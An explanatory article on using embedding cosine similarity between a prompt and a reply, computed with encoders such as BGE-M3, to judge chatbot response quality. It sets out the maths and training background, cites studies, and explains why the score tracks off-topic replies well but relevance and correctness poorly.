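# Semantic similarity between prompt and reply as a measure of response quality in dialogue

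## What the score is and what it is taken to show

Prompt–reply similarity is an automatic score for one turn of a conversation that measures how similar a reply is to the prompt before it. The prompt can be a question, a request or any other remark, and the reply can come from a chatbot or a person. A language model called an encoder converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which can be treated as a direction in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Developers use it to catch off-topic replies. Some also average it over many exchanges and conclude that the system with the highest average answers best.

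### The calculation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "When does the library close on Fridays?", and gets the reply "It shuts at six." An encoder such as BGE-M3, a multilingual model built mainly for search, computes one embedding for the question and, separately, another for the reply. Write **p** for the prompt's embedding and **r** for the reply's. The score is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{r})=\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

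The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and the reply is (4, 3), the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A reply about parking permits might be (4, −3). Its products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so it is at a right angle to the question and scores 0. A reply at (8, 6) would also score 0.96, because it points in the same direction as (4, 3) and length doesn't affect the score. The lowest possible score is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions.

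At no step does the library's timetable enter the calculation.

### Relevance, correctness and quality

People treat the score as a sign of the reply's relevance, and sometimes of its correctness or overall quality. If someone asks when the library closes on Friday, "It shuts at six" is relevant because it gives a closing time. It is correct only if the library does shut at six that day. Its overall quality also depends on things such as whether it mentions that this Friday is a public holiday and whether its tone is pleasant.

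Even a perfect measure of relevance, carefully defined, would leave a good deal of quality unmeasured. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* gives instructions for an LLM judge, a large language model that grades replies. The judge must mark a reply irrelevant if it answers a related but different question, or only part of a multi-part question. Refusals also count as irrelevant, even when refusing was right, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. The judge is told to ignore style, length and factual correctness, so a reply that confidently gives the wrong closing time still counts as relevant.

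### Other scores that use the same formula

Many evaluations of language models use cosine similarity between embeddings, often under similar names. They use the same formula but compare different pairs of texts.

Reference similarity compares the reply with a known good answer. In *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, part of the documentation for the programming framework LlamaIndex, the question does not affect the score. The example there compares "The sky is yellow" with the reference "The sky is blue" and gets 0.918, well above the passing threshold, and the documentation warns that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. This wrong answer passes even when it is compared with the right one, whereas prompt–reply similarity compares the reply only with the question.

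Semantic similarity can also measure consistency, by comparing several replies to the same prompt with each other. Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, took 61 messages from online chats between pairs of people solving science problems and had four OpenAI models reply to each message 100 times. Average similarity was 0.715 to 0.795 between replies from the same model and 0.443 to 0.604 between replies from different models. High similarity does not show that the replies are good, since a model that gave the same useless reply 100 times would score 1.

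Developers build many of these encoders for retrieval. A search system embeds a query and a store of documents, then returns the documents with the highest cosines. The size of the cosine hardly matters as long as the right document ranks first. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search system for telecom documents in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The encoder Jina v3 had the highest average cosine for its top-ranked passage, 0.759, but put the correct passage among its top three for only 13.5% of questions. BGE-M3 averaged 0.704 but succeeded on 28.5%.

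A more closely related metric causes more confusion because it is often called "answer relevancy". In *Response Relevancy*, a metric from the widely used evaluation library Ragas, a language model first writes three questions that the reply would answer. The score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the original one, so the metric compares questions with each other rather than the prompt with the reply. Ragas describes the score as a measure of how well the reply fits the question, not of its factual accuracy.

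Ros and colleagues used BGE-M3 to compute both this score and reference similarity for five language models on the same 200 questions. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each reply's statements against an expert's answer.

| Model | Original question and questions rebuilt from the reply (cosine) | Reply and reference answer (cosine) | Factual correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.352 |
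| Llama-SEA-LION-v2 8B | 0.831 | 0.766 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.808 | 0.648 | 0.380 |
| Sailor2 8B | 0.802 | 0.606 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.303 |

Llama-SEA-LION ranks second on both cosines but last on factual correctness, while Qwen3 8B, the most accurate of the five models, ranks third on one cosine and fourth on the other. No Khmer speakers checked the correctness scores, so their exact values are somewhat uncertain. Neither cosine measures the similarity between prompt and reply. Both use something that prompt–reply similarity does not, a reference answer in one case and a language model in the other, yet neither ranks the models by accuracy.

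### Why people use it

Prompt–reply similarity is appealing because it needs only the two texts, which every chat log already contains. Nobody has to write model answers. Evidently AI's *LLM evaluation metrics and methods, explained simply* (2025), a guide from a company that makes testing software, notes that these are difficult or impractical to produce for chatbot conversations and creative writing, and that live monitoring requires scoring replies as they arrive. There is also no need to pay human raters or a large language model (LLM) acting as one. The computation is quick. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner*, the documentation of a filter for chatbot output, reports an average of about 36 milliseconds per check on a modest Amazon server with no graphics processor, once the encoder has been converted to a faster format. The same texts also get the same score every time, which an LLM judge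 can't guarantee. Since BGE-M3 handles more than a hundred languages, the same few lines of code can score a conversation in Khmer or in English.

Software makers explicitly recommend the score for judging relevance. Dral and Samuylova, who created the Evidently software, teach that embedding similarity can be used without a reference answer to assess how relevant a response is to the user's query. In Evidently AI's *All descriptors*, the example for the similarity function compares a column of questions with a column of answers, and the accompanying scale labels 0 "different", 0.5 "unrelated" and 1 "identical". Protect AI's example shows its filter rejecting a reply about the Eiffel Tower to a question about mitochondria, and the sample code sets the cut-off at 0.5. WhyLabs' *Language Models*, the manual for a monitoring tool, lists similarity between prompts and responses under text relevance.

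H2O Eval Studio goes furthest. Its manual, *Evaluators*, describes a relevancy score, which is the highest cosine similarity between the question and any sentence of the answer. The software averages this score over the test questions, reports a problem for any model whose average falls below 0.75, and names the best-performing model, so a user can rank chatbots without anyone reading a reply.

Some practitioners object to using similarity metrics to judge response quality. The hamel.dev advice page for engineers, *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?*, says these metrics can be useful in search and in measuring how varied a system's outputs are, but quotes the complaint that "the abuse of generic metrics is endemic."

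The score grew out of the failure of an earlier one. By 2016 many researchers were grading chatbots by how closely each reply matched the one a person had given in the recorded conversation (the reference). Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three such measures built on word embeddings had rank correlations of only 0.21 to 0.23 with the Twitter ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation) and no significant correlation on Ubuntu, while the ratings from two halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95. One reason is that a prompt can have many good replies. Someone who suggests a film may hear an eager yes or a plea to do something more active, and the two have little in common.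 Liu and colleagues proposed looking for metrics that take account of the conversation itself, and comparing the reply with the prompt seemed to offer a way to do that without a reference. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, tried the plain cosine between query and reply on two Chinese chatbots. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.23 for one and 0.38 for the other, against 0.28 and 0.34 for the same calculation with a reference, so dropping the reference made little difference. (A network that they trained to tell real replies from random ones did better than either, at 0.43 and 0.41.) A year later Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, defined the coherence of a dialogue as this cosine and built a training set from film subtitles that scored at least 0.68. *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained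 Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2021) also used it as a simple coherence metric, and noted that its performance depends heavily on the choice of encoder.

### Five assumptions

Treating the cosine as a measure of relevance, and an average of cosines as a basis for ranking, requires five assumptions. Any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Ordering: for one prompt, the more relevant reply scores higher. "It shuts at six" should beat "The library has a new café."
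2. Steady rise: a higher score is better all the way up. A reply at 0.95 should be better than one at 0.75, though the surest way to score 1 is to repeat the question word for word.
3. Comparability: scores for different prompts lie on one scale. A 0.7 for the library question should mean the same degree of relevance as a 0.7 for a request to write a poem.
4. Even treatment: the score does not favour a speaker's length, style or language. "Six" from a busy librarian should do as well as a chatbot's full paragraph with the same information.
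5. Relevance to quality: a relevant reply is a good and correct one. "It shuts at nine" should be as good as it is relevant, even when the doors close at six.

Different uses of the score depend on different assumptions in the list. Picking the more relevant of two replies to the same question requires only ordering. A filter like Protect AI's also requires comparability, because it applies one cut-off to every prompt. Ranking chatbots against people requires even treatment, because the two write so differently, and calling the winner the better answerer also requires the fifth assumption.

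The easiest assumption to overlook is that scores are comparable from one prompt to the next. *SciRet* (2026), a study of search in scientific papers, includes a small check of BGE-M3 with three types of medical query. For a query about a biomedical term, a related passage scored 0.81 and an unrelated one 0.65. For a query about treatment, the scores were 0.83 and 0.42. A score of 0.6 would fall below the unrelated passage in the first case and well above it in the second. These few values come from search queries, so they can only hint at what happens in conversation, but they already suggest a problem with using a single cut-off.

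Averaging hides the problem but does not always remove it. If every chatbot answers the same prompts, a prompt that raises all scores by the same amount raises every average equally, and the ranking stays the same. But prompts also differ in how far apart they spread the scores. Related and unrelated passages were 0.16 apart for the biomedical term and 0.41 apart for treatment, so a prompt of the second kind would count for more than twice as much in the average, although nobody chose that weighting. In live logs, where each system or person gets different prompts, the increases do not cancel out either, and a speaker can rank higher because of the prompts they received.

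## How BGE-M3 turns a prompt and a reply into one number

Scores can differ from one prompt to the next even when the replies are equally good, in large part because of how BGE-M3 computes an embedding and what its developers trained it to do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the University of Science and Technology of China developed the model.

### From text to vector

BGE-M3 first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 250,000. In the worked examples on BAAI's documentation page *BGE-M3*, the question "What is BGE M3?" becomes seven tokens: "What", "is", "B", "GE", "M", "3" and the question mark. The misspelt word "Defination" becomes "De", "fin" and "ation". The software also adds a marker called CLS, which doesn't represent a word, to the start of every text.

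Each token, including the marker, starts as a list of 1,024 numbers. The text then passes through 24 layers, and each layer revises every token's list using the lists of the other tokens. This is how "close" can end up with different numbers in "When does the library close?" and in "a close friend". The CLS marker has no meaning of its own, so its final list depends on the rest of the text. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, use that one list as the embedding of the whole text, after dividing it by its length:

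$$\mathbf{e}=\frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{CLS}}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{CLS}}\rVert},\qquad s_{\text{dense}}=\mathbf{e}_{\text{prompt}}\cdot\mathbf{e}_{\text{reply}}$$

Here **h** is the marker's list of numbers after the last layer. Every embedding now has length 1, so the denominator of the cosine formula is 1 and the cosine equals the numerator, which is called the inner product.

The encoder processes the prompt and the reply separately, so it gives "It shuts at six" the same embedding whether the question was about a library, a swimming pool or a pharmacy. The two embeddings are combined only in the final multiplication, whereas a cross-encoder processes both texts together from the start.

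The calculation does not distinguish a question from an answer, so swapping the prompt and the reply leaves the score unchanged. For earlier BGE models, BAAI recommended putting an instruction in front of a short search query, which marked it as the query. According to the model card, BAAI's *BGE-M3*, M3 does not need one.

### Three scores from one model

BGE-M3 can score the same two texts in three ways. "Cosine similarity" normally refers to the dense score, the one described above.

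For the sparse score, the model gives each token a weight for its importance in the text. The software multiplies the two weights of every token that occurs in both the prompt and the reply, then adds up the products. The multi-vector score uses an embedding for each token instead of one for the whole text. For each token in the prompt, the software finds the most similar token in the reply, then averages the similarity scores of these pairs.

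BAAI applies all three to the question "What is BGE M3?", pairing it once with a sentence that describes BGE-M3 and once with a sentence about BM25, a classic keyword search formula.

| Score | Question with the right description | Question with the BM25 description |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (cosine) | 0.626 | 0.347 |
| Sparse | 0.196 | 0.009 |
| Multi-vector | 0.780 | 0.462 |
| Equal-weight average of the three | 0.534 | 0.273 |

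"The BGE-M3 score" could mean any of four numbers for the same pair unless the report specifies which one. A cut-off borrowed from elsewhere can also mislead. The right description answers the question directly, but its dense score is 0.626, well below the 0.75 average under which H2O Eval Studio reports a problem.

A single vector also has limited room for detail. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the dense score gave much better search results than the sparse score on ordinary passages in 18 languages (69.2 against 53.9 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality), but worse results on long documents in 13 languages (52.5 against 62.2). Chen and colleagues noticed that long texts such as news articles tend to open with a summary, so a model can learn to match them by their first sentences alone. To discourage this, they split only about 0.2% of passages into three segments and shuffled the order.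 The opening of a long reply may therefore count for more than the rest, although this is inferred from the training procedure rather than measured.

### What "close" means to this model

Contrastive training requires pairs of texts that belong together. Chen and colleagues began with 1.2 billion pairs in 194 languages. They took most of these from the structure of existing material, such as a title and the text under it, and added sentences with their translations. They then used smaller labelled sets. The eight English sets include search queries, trivia questions and biomedical questions, paired with passages that answer them, and inference data, in which one sentence follows from another. Finally, they had the language model GPT-3.5 write questions about paragraphs from long articles, which added about 41,000 pairs.

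The kinds of pair differ in what makes the two texts partners. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of pair | Example | Why the texts are partners |
|---|---|---|
| Title and body | "New library hours" and the notice below it | The body expands on the title |
| Instruction and output | "Write a sign for the library door" and the sign | The output carries out the instruction |
| Sentence and translation | "The library is closed" and "La bibliothèque est fermée" | Both say the same thing |
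| Question and passage | "When does the library close?" and a page of opening hours | The passage contains the answer |
| Inference | "The library shuts at six" and "The library isn't open all night" | The second follows from the first |

A high cosine between two texts therefore means roughly that they are likely to be paired in one of these ways. The pairs include perfect translations, which add nothing to the original, and useful passages, which supply what a question lacks. Both kinds should score high, so a high score can mean that a reply answers the prompt or merely that it says much the same thing.

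The training pairs also differ from chat. None of the eight labelled English datasets records casual conversation, where "Six" or "Ask Maria, she works there" would be a good reply. Instruction–output pairs are closer to chatbot exchanges, but Chen and colleagues mix them with titles, abstracts and translations from many other sources.

### No common scale for different prompts

The training objective is a formula called the InfoNCE loss. It takes a query, its true partner and a set of other passages. If *q* is the query, *p*\* its partner, *P′* the set of other passages and *s* the score, the loss for that query is

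$$L(q)=-\log\frac{\exp\left(s(q,p^*)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{p\in\{p^*\}\cup P'}\exp\left(s(q,p)/\tau\right)}$$

The constant τ is the temperature. The fraction is the true partner's share, between 0 and 1. When the partner scores far above every other passage, its share is nearly 1 and the loss is nearly 0. If another passage scores as high, the share drops to a half or less and the loss rises. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss.

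The other passages come mainly from the rest of the batch, the group of examples processed together. In the later stage of training, Chen and colleagues also give each query seven hard negatives, which are wrong passages chosen because they are difficult to tell from the right one.

Now suppose that one query's scores all rise by the same amount, *c*. Each term in the fraction gains the same factor, which cancels:

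$$\frac{e^{c/\tau}\exp\left(s(q,p^*)/\tau\right)}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_{p}\exp\left(s(q,p)/\tau\right)}=\frac{\exp\left(s(q,p^*)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{p}\exp\left(s(q,p)/\tau\right)}$$

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores for the same prompt. Suppose the right reply to one prompt scores 0.85 and two wrong replies score 0.75 and 0.70, while the corresponding scores for a second prompt are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. At a temperature of 0.02, the loss is about 0.007 for both prompts. The loss does not penalize the model for scoring a wrong reply to the first prompt 0.20 higher than the right reply to the second.

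BGE-M3's full objective adds a step called self-knowledge distillation, in which Chen and colleagues train the dense, sparse and multi-vector scores to match a blend of all three. This step also turns the scores into shares among the candidates for one query, so the constant cancels here too.

The published loss compares different passages for the same query, but not different queries for the same passage. Developers of some other encoders train with both comparisons. Raising all of one prompt's scores would then increase the loss, because that prompt would start to score higher with other replies than the prompts those replies actually answer.

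Cosines can't shift freely, however. They can't exceed 1, so if the right reply is at 0.85 the scores can rise by at most 0.15. The encoder also has to produce the whole set of scores from one vector per text, which ties the level of the scores to their spread. To see how, suppose that all embeddings partly point in some shared direction. Let *a* be the prompt's component in that direction, *b* the component of every reply, and *x* the cosine between what is left of the prompt and what is left of the reply. Then

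$$\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{r})=ab+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;x$$

With *b* at 0.6, the score is 0.36 + 0.64*x* for a prompt with *a* = 0.6 and 0.48 + 0.48*x* for a prompt with *a* = 0.8. If *x* is 0.5 for a good reply and 0 for an unrelated one, the first prompt has scores of 0.68 and 0.36, and the second has scores of 0.72 and 0.48. The second prompt has higher scores for both replies but a smaller gap between them. Of the two medical queries in *SciRet*, the one with the higher score for an unrelated passage also had the smaller gap. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but two queries can't show that a shared direction was the cause.

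BGE-M3's training gives some support to the ordering assumption, because the loss directly compares candidates for the same prompt. It does not support comparing scores across prompts, which a ranking requires when its entrants answer different prompts. A shuffled baseline, made by pairing a prompt with replies from other conversations, can show how high that prompt's scores are with unrelated replies.

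### Temperature and the range of scores

Temperature determines how large a gap between scores is large enough. For two candidates whose scores differ by Δ, the formula gives odds of

$$\exp(\Delta/\tau)$$

in favour of the higher one. With a gap of 0.05, the odds are about 148 to 1 at a temperature of 0.01, about 12 to 1 at 0.02, and less than 2 to 1 at 0.1. At a low temperature, then, a model can separate right from wrong almost perfectly in the eyes of the loss while all its scores sit within a narrow band.

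Chen and colleagues list learning rates, training steps and the number of negatives for M3, but not the temperature. The closest available figure is the default of 0.02 in BAAI's *Arguments*, the settings for the M3 training code, which people can use to adapt the model to their own data. The released model may not have been trained with that value. If it was, the gap of 0.28 between the right and wrong descriptions in the table of three scores means odds of about a million to one in favor of the right one, and training would gain almost nothing by pushing the wrong one's score lower.

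The developers have warned users about the effect in their older models. In *FlagEmbedding*, the documentation for an earlier English encoder, BAAI explains that two dissimilar sentences can score above 0.5 because scores from the original BGE model lie roughly between 0.6 and 1. It attributes this range to training at a temperature of 0.01. BAAI advises users to rely on the order of the scores rather than their absolute value, and to base any cut-off on the scores from their own data, perhaps 0.8, 0.85 or even 0.9. It released version 1.5 partly to ease the problem.

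That range does not apply to M3, where a mismatched pair in BAAI's example scores 0.35. A cut-off of 0.8 that works for the older model would reject both correct pairs in that example, which score 0.63 and 0.68. On Evidently's scale, 0.5 means "unrelated", which would be too low for the older model, where even unrelated texts score higher.

Another encoder, E5, behaves like the older BGE. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called GiliGold described trying to find two texts that E5 would score as different. "How are you feeling?" and a remark about being born in Germany in 1933 scored 0.76. "Beautiful" and "wound" scored 0.85, and the random letters "ajkshdk" scored 0.82 with "here". One of E5's developers replied that scores fall between about 0.7 and 1 because the model was trained with a temperature of 0.01,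 and suggested a formula to stretch them to run from −1 to 1.

Stretching makes the numbers look more natural but doesn't put prompts on a common scale, because it moves every score by the same rule. In GiliGold's examples, pairs of unrelated single words scored between 0.79 and 0.85, while pairs of unrelated sentences scored around 0.75. The single words would still score higher after stretching. The score for unrelated text therefore seems to depend on the kind of text, though part of the difference may come from the label "query:", which E5 expects at the start of a text and which makes up a larger share of a one-word input.

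Low temperature probably isn't the whole explanation for high scores. At 0.01, a passage that scores 0.10 below the true partner has only about 1/22,000 of the partner's weight in the formula, so the loss hardly changes if an off-topic passage moves further away. This allows scores to bunch together near the top but doesn't force them to. In *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training* (2025), Dinu, Barrett and colleagues trained otherwise identical encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and used each to compare a sample of 5,000 texts. The average cosine rose as the temperature increased from 0.04 to 0.06, then slowly fell. They could not train strong models below 0.04, so the experiment doesn't cover the settings that BAAI and E5's developer discuss. They also found that lower temperatures improved search while higher ones improved the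 grouping of texts by subject. Developers who build an encoder for search therefore have good reason to pick a low temperature, whatever its effect on the scores.

Scores can be higher still when an encoder has had no contrastive training. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They compared each answer with a summary of people's replies, so they measured reference similarity, not prompt–reply similarity. They computed the embeddings by averaging the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a general language model related to the one BGE-M3 builds on. The average similarity score for each of the four models was between 0.991 and 0.995.

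The examples Krishnappa and colleagues give make it hard to accept their conclusion that the models preserve the meaning of the human replies in different words. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. Its answer scored 0.995 against a reference that mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart. Another model answered a question about words people use at work with a bare list beginning "Hello, thanks, please", which scored 0.98 against a reference that described the kinds of reply people had given. A separate classifier labelled 86% to 90% of answers as neither following from the reference nor contradicting it.

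More likely, averaging RoBERTa-large's token vectors gives almost any two English passages a cosine close to 1. Scoring answers against references for other questions would test this. If those pairs also scored 0.98 or 0.99, an average of 0.995 would be little evidence of shared meaning. BAAI says its own pre-trained models can't be used for similarity until they have had contrastive training. The small differences in the Reddit study may still be informative, since the cosine had the same top two models as two finer-grained measures, though it reversed the order of the bottom two.

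### When cosines are arbitrary

Cosines between embeddings can also be meaningless, which is a more basic problem than how high the scores are or how far apart. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a class of simple models used in recommendation systems.

Such a system might predict a viewer's interest in a film from the inner product of their embeddings, without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has embedding (2, 1). The predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 for the first film and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. The films' embeddings are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0.

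Multiplying every film's first number by 3 and dividing every viewer's first number by 3 moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the viewer to (⅔, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Rescaling the second numbers instead would give a cosine of −0.8. All three versions fit the data equally well because their predictions are identical.

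Whether training settles on one version depends on the penalty it uses to keep the numbers small. Let *X* be the table of who watched what, *B* the film embeddings and *XA* the viewer embeddings. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\;\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

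In the upper objective, *A* and *B* appear only as a product. Rescaling one and reversing the change in the other leaves the product unchanged, so infinitely many solutions are equally good but give different cosines. If the embeddings have as many entries as there are films, one of those solutions gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. The lower objective penalises the viewer and film embeddings separately, which fixes the scaling. The solution can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change angles, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are also the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, they found that different permissible rescalings produced very different patterns of cosines from the same data.

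This proof does not cover BGE-M3. Chen and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 before they compute the dense score, and the loss uses that score. Stretching one coordinate would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training does not leave the scaling arbitrary. Steck and colleagues recommend training on the cosine as a remedy. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, because such models combine several penalties in different layers, but they do not prove this. Their concern applies more naturally to the averaged RoBERTa vectors in the Reddit study, since RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in missing words, without any cosine between two texts. BGE-M3's training constrains the angles as a whole but leaves the level and spread of each prompt's scores loosely constrained.

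### Topic, meaning and form

Even a well-determined cosine combines several kinds of similarity into one number. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They measured similarity between replies to the same prompt, rather than between prompt and reply. They also used a different encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so their figures may not hold exactly for BGE-M3.

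Topic has a large effect on the cosine. In a pool of answers from 18 models to 279 prompts, two answers picked at random had an average cosine of about 0.11. The average was 0.82 for answers to the same prompt from different models, and 0.90 when the model was also the same. Sharing a prompt accounted for most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.90, though answers to the same prompt share more than a topic, including the kind of text requested.

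The cosine tracks meaning less closely than the name "semantic similarity" suggests. Qiu and colleagues had three people rate each of 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. The cosine's rank correlation was 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, and the correlation with form was not statistically significant. Comparing answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606, so the encoder seems to capture details that are lost when one vector represents the whole answer. One pair had a cosine of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

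Some aspects of form affect the score. Across 500 pairs, the cosine correlated at 0.53 to 0.54 with similarity in grammar, such as the mix of nouns and verbs, and at about 0.63 to 0.65 with measures of shared wording. It was almost unrelated to whether the answers had similar lengths (0.075) or both used headings (−0.020). The correlations with grammar and wording can't show how much either matters in itself, since texts that say the same thing tend to share both.

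Shared wording also directly affects BGE-M3's dense score. During distillation, Chen and colleagues use a blend of scores as the teacher, and this blend includes the sparse score at a weight of 0.3, against 1 for each of the other two. Training therefore slightly raises the cosine for pairs that share important tokens. Distillation improved dense search on the 18-language test from 68.7 to 69.2, but this gain doesn't show how much the scores themselves changed.

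## How well the score tracks relevance as people judge it

BGE-M3's training gives some support to the assumption that, of two replies to the same prompt, the more relevant one has the higher cosine similarity to the prompt. But the training pairs differ from chat, so only human ratings can show whether this holds in conversation.

Raters also need a definition of relevance, and definitions differ. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022), in *Relevance in Dialogue*, use the common definition that replies should be "on-topic with the immediate dialogue history". By that standard, "The library has a new café" is a fairly relevant reply to a question about closing time. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a test for voice assistants that can listen and speak at once, uses a stricter scale, on which an LLM judge gives 2 to a relevant and responsive reply, 1 to a vague, generic or incomplete one, and 0 to an unrelated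 one, regardless of factual accuracy. The café reply would get 1 at best. Cosine similarity probably suits the looser definition better, because changing the topic alters most of what an embedding represents, while failing to answer may alter very little.

### Off-topic replies are the easy case

Encoders like BGE-M3 are good at finding passages that answer a question. Picking the real reply to a prompt from among replies to other conversations is nearly the same task, since most of the wrong candidates in a search are also off topic. So real replies should usually score above the shuffled baseline.

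Ranking several on-topic replies is much harder. Suppose the replies to the question about Friday closing time are "It shuts at six", "It shuts early on Fridays" and "Fridays are quiet at the library". Only "It shuts at six" fully answers the question, yet the remark about quiet Fridays shares more of its words. All three replies have the same subject, and the important difference between them is a detail that may barely affect a single vector. The averages that Qiu and colleagues found are consistent with this, since most of the distance between two answers disappears when they respond to the same prompt.

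This affects how to read any correlation between the score and human ratings. Suppose a share *w* of the replies in a test are off-topic, and that both the score and the ratings are lower for those replies by *d* standard deviations, measured within each group. Suppose also that the score is useless within each group, so that it says nothing about which on-topic reply is better. The correlation over all the replies is then

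$$r=\frac{w(1-w)\,d^2}{1+w(1-w)\,d^2}$$

When *d* is 2 and half the replies are off-topic, the correlation is 0.50. It falls to 0.26 when one in ten is off-topic, and to 0 when none are. A score that cannot rank on-topic replies can therefore correlate quite well with human judgement if the test contains enough off-topic ones.

*Predictive Engagement* (2019) reports that, for replies from an early neural chatbot, a relevance score barely improved when combined with a measure of how engaging each reply was. The suggested reason is that the chatbot produced so many off-topic replies, which the relevance score could already detect.

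*Augmenting Neural Response Generation with Context-Aware Topical Attention* (2018) compares four early chatbots on exchanges from Reddit. The researchers computed the distance (one minus the cosine) between each reply and the remark before it, so a lower number means greater similarity. Five people rated a sample of the replies on a four-point scale, on which "Poor" meant grammatical but completely off-topic.

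| Chatbot | Average distance from the prompt | Replies rated off-topic | Replies rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| THRED | 0.649 | 10.3% | 36.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 0.672 | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| TA-Seq2Seq | 0.702 | 30.1% | 17.1% |
| HRED | 0.720 | 31.3% | 14.5% |

The average distance ranks the four chatbots in the same order as the share of excellent replies. This is a success for the score, but four systems is a small sample, and the distance included a penalty for stock phrases such as "i'm not sure", which lie close to many prompts. The plain cosine might not have given the same order. The chatbots also differed greatly in how often they went off-topic, which is the difference the score is best suited to detect. Chatbots now seldom change the subject when someone asks them a question, so two current ones would differ much less in this respect.

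Other kinds of metric also have trouble with fine distinctions. *CausalScore* (2024) describes a GPT-4-based metric that often gave the human reply its top score but failed to rank the chatbots' replies properly. In a worked example, BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference, gave all the chatbots' replies similar scores, though people saw clear differences in their relevance.

### Correlations with human ratings

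Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into a bet. Pick two replies at random and guess that the one with the higher cosine also has the higher human rating. If scores and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of being right is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If the score and people's relevance ratings have a correlation of 0.1, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen replies has a 53% chance of also being the one people rate as more relevant. The chance is 60% at a correlation of 0.3, 63% at 0.4 and 70% at 0.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that scores and ratings are normally distributed, and real ratings take only a few whole-number values.

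Some of the better results for the score come from *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2019). Five native English speakers rated chatbot replies to 150 exchanges from Reddit and 150 from film subtitles. The researchers again measured distance rather than similarity, so their correlations are negative. The figures below reverse the sign to give the correlation between similarity to the last remark and the human rating.

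| Encoder | Reddit | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.178 | 0.404 |
| BERT | 0.214 | 0.337 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.287 | 0.320 |

Most of these prompt-based scores beat the reference-based scores in the same test, the best of which reached 0.208 on Reddit and 0.196 on subtitles, so a developer without reference answers would have lost nothing by using the prompt instead. But the best encoder on Reddit was the worst on subtitles, and vice versa, so a developer who tested on only one kind of conversation would have picked the wrong encoder for the other.

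Off-topic replies could also account for much of the correlation. Dziri and colleagues used the same rating procedure as in the comparison of four chatbots, where between a tenth and a third of each chatbot's Reddit replies were off-topic. For such a mix, with a gap of two standard deviations, the formula for a score that can't rank on-topic replies gives correlations of about 0.27 to 0.46. The observed correlations are no higher. The study does not report a separate correlation for replies rated "Good" or "Excellent", which would show how well the score ranks them.

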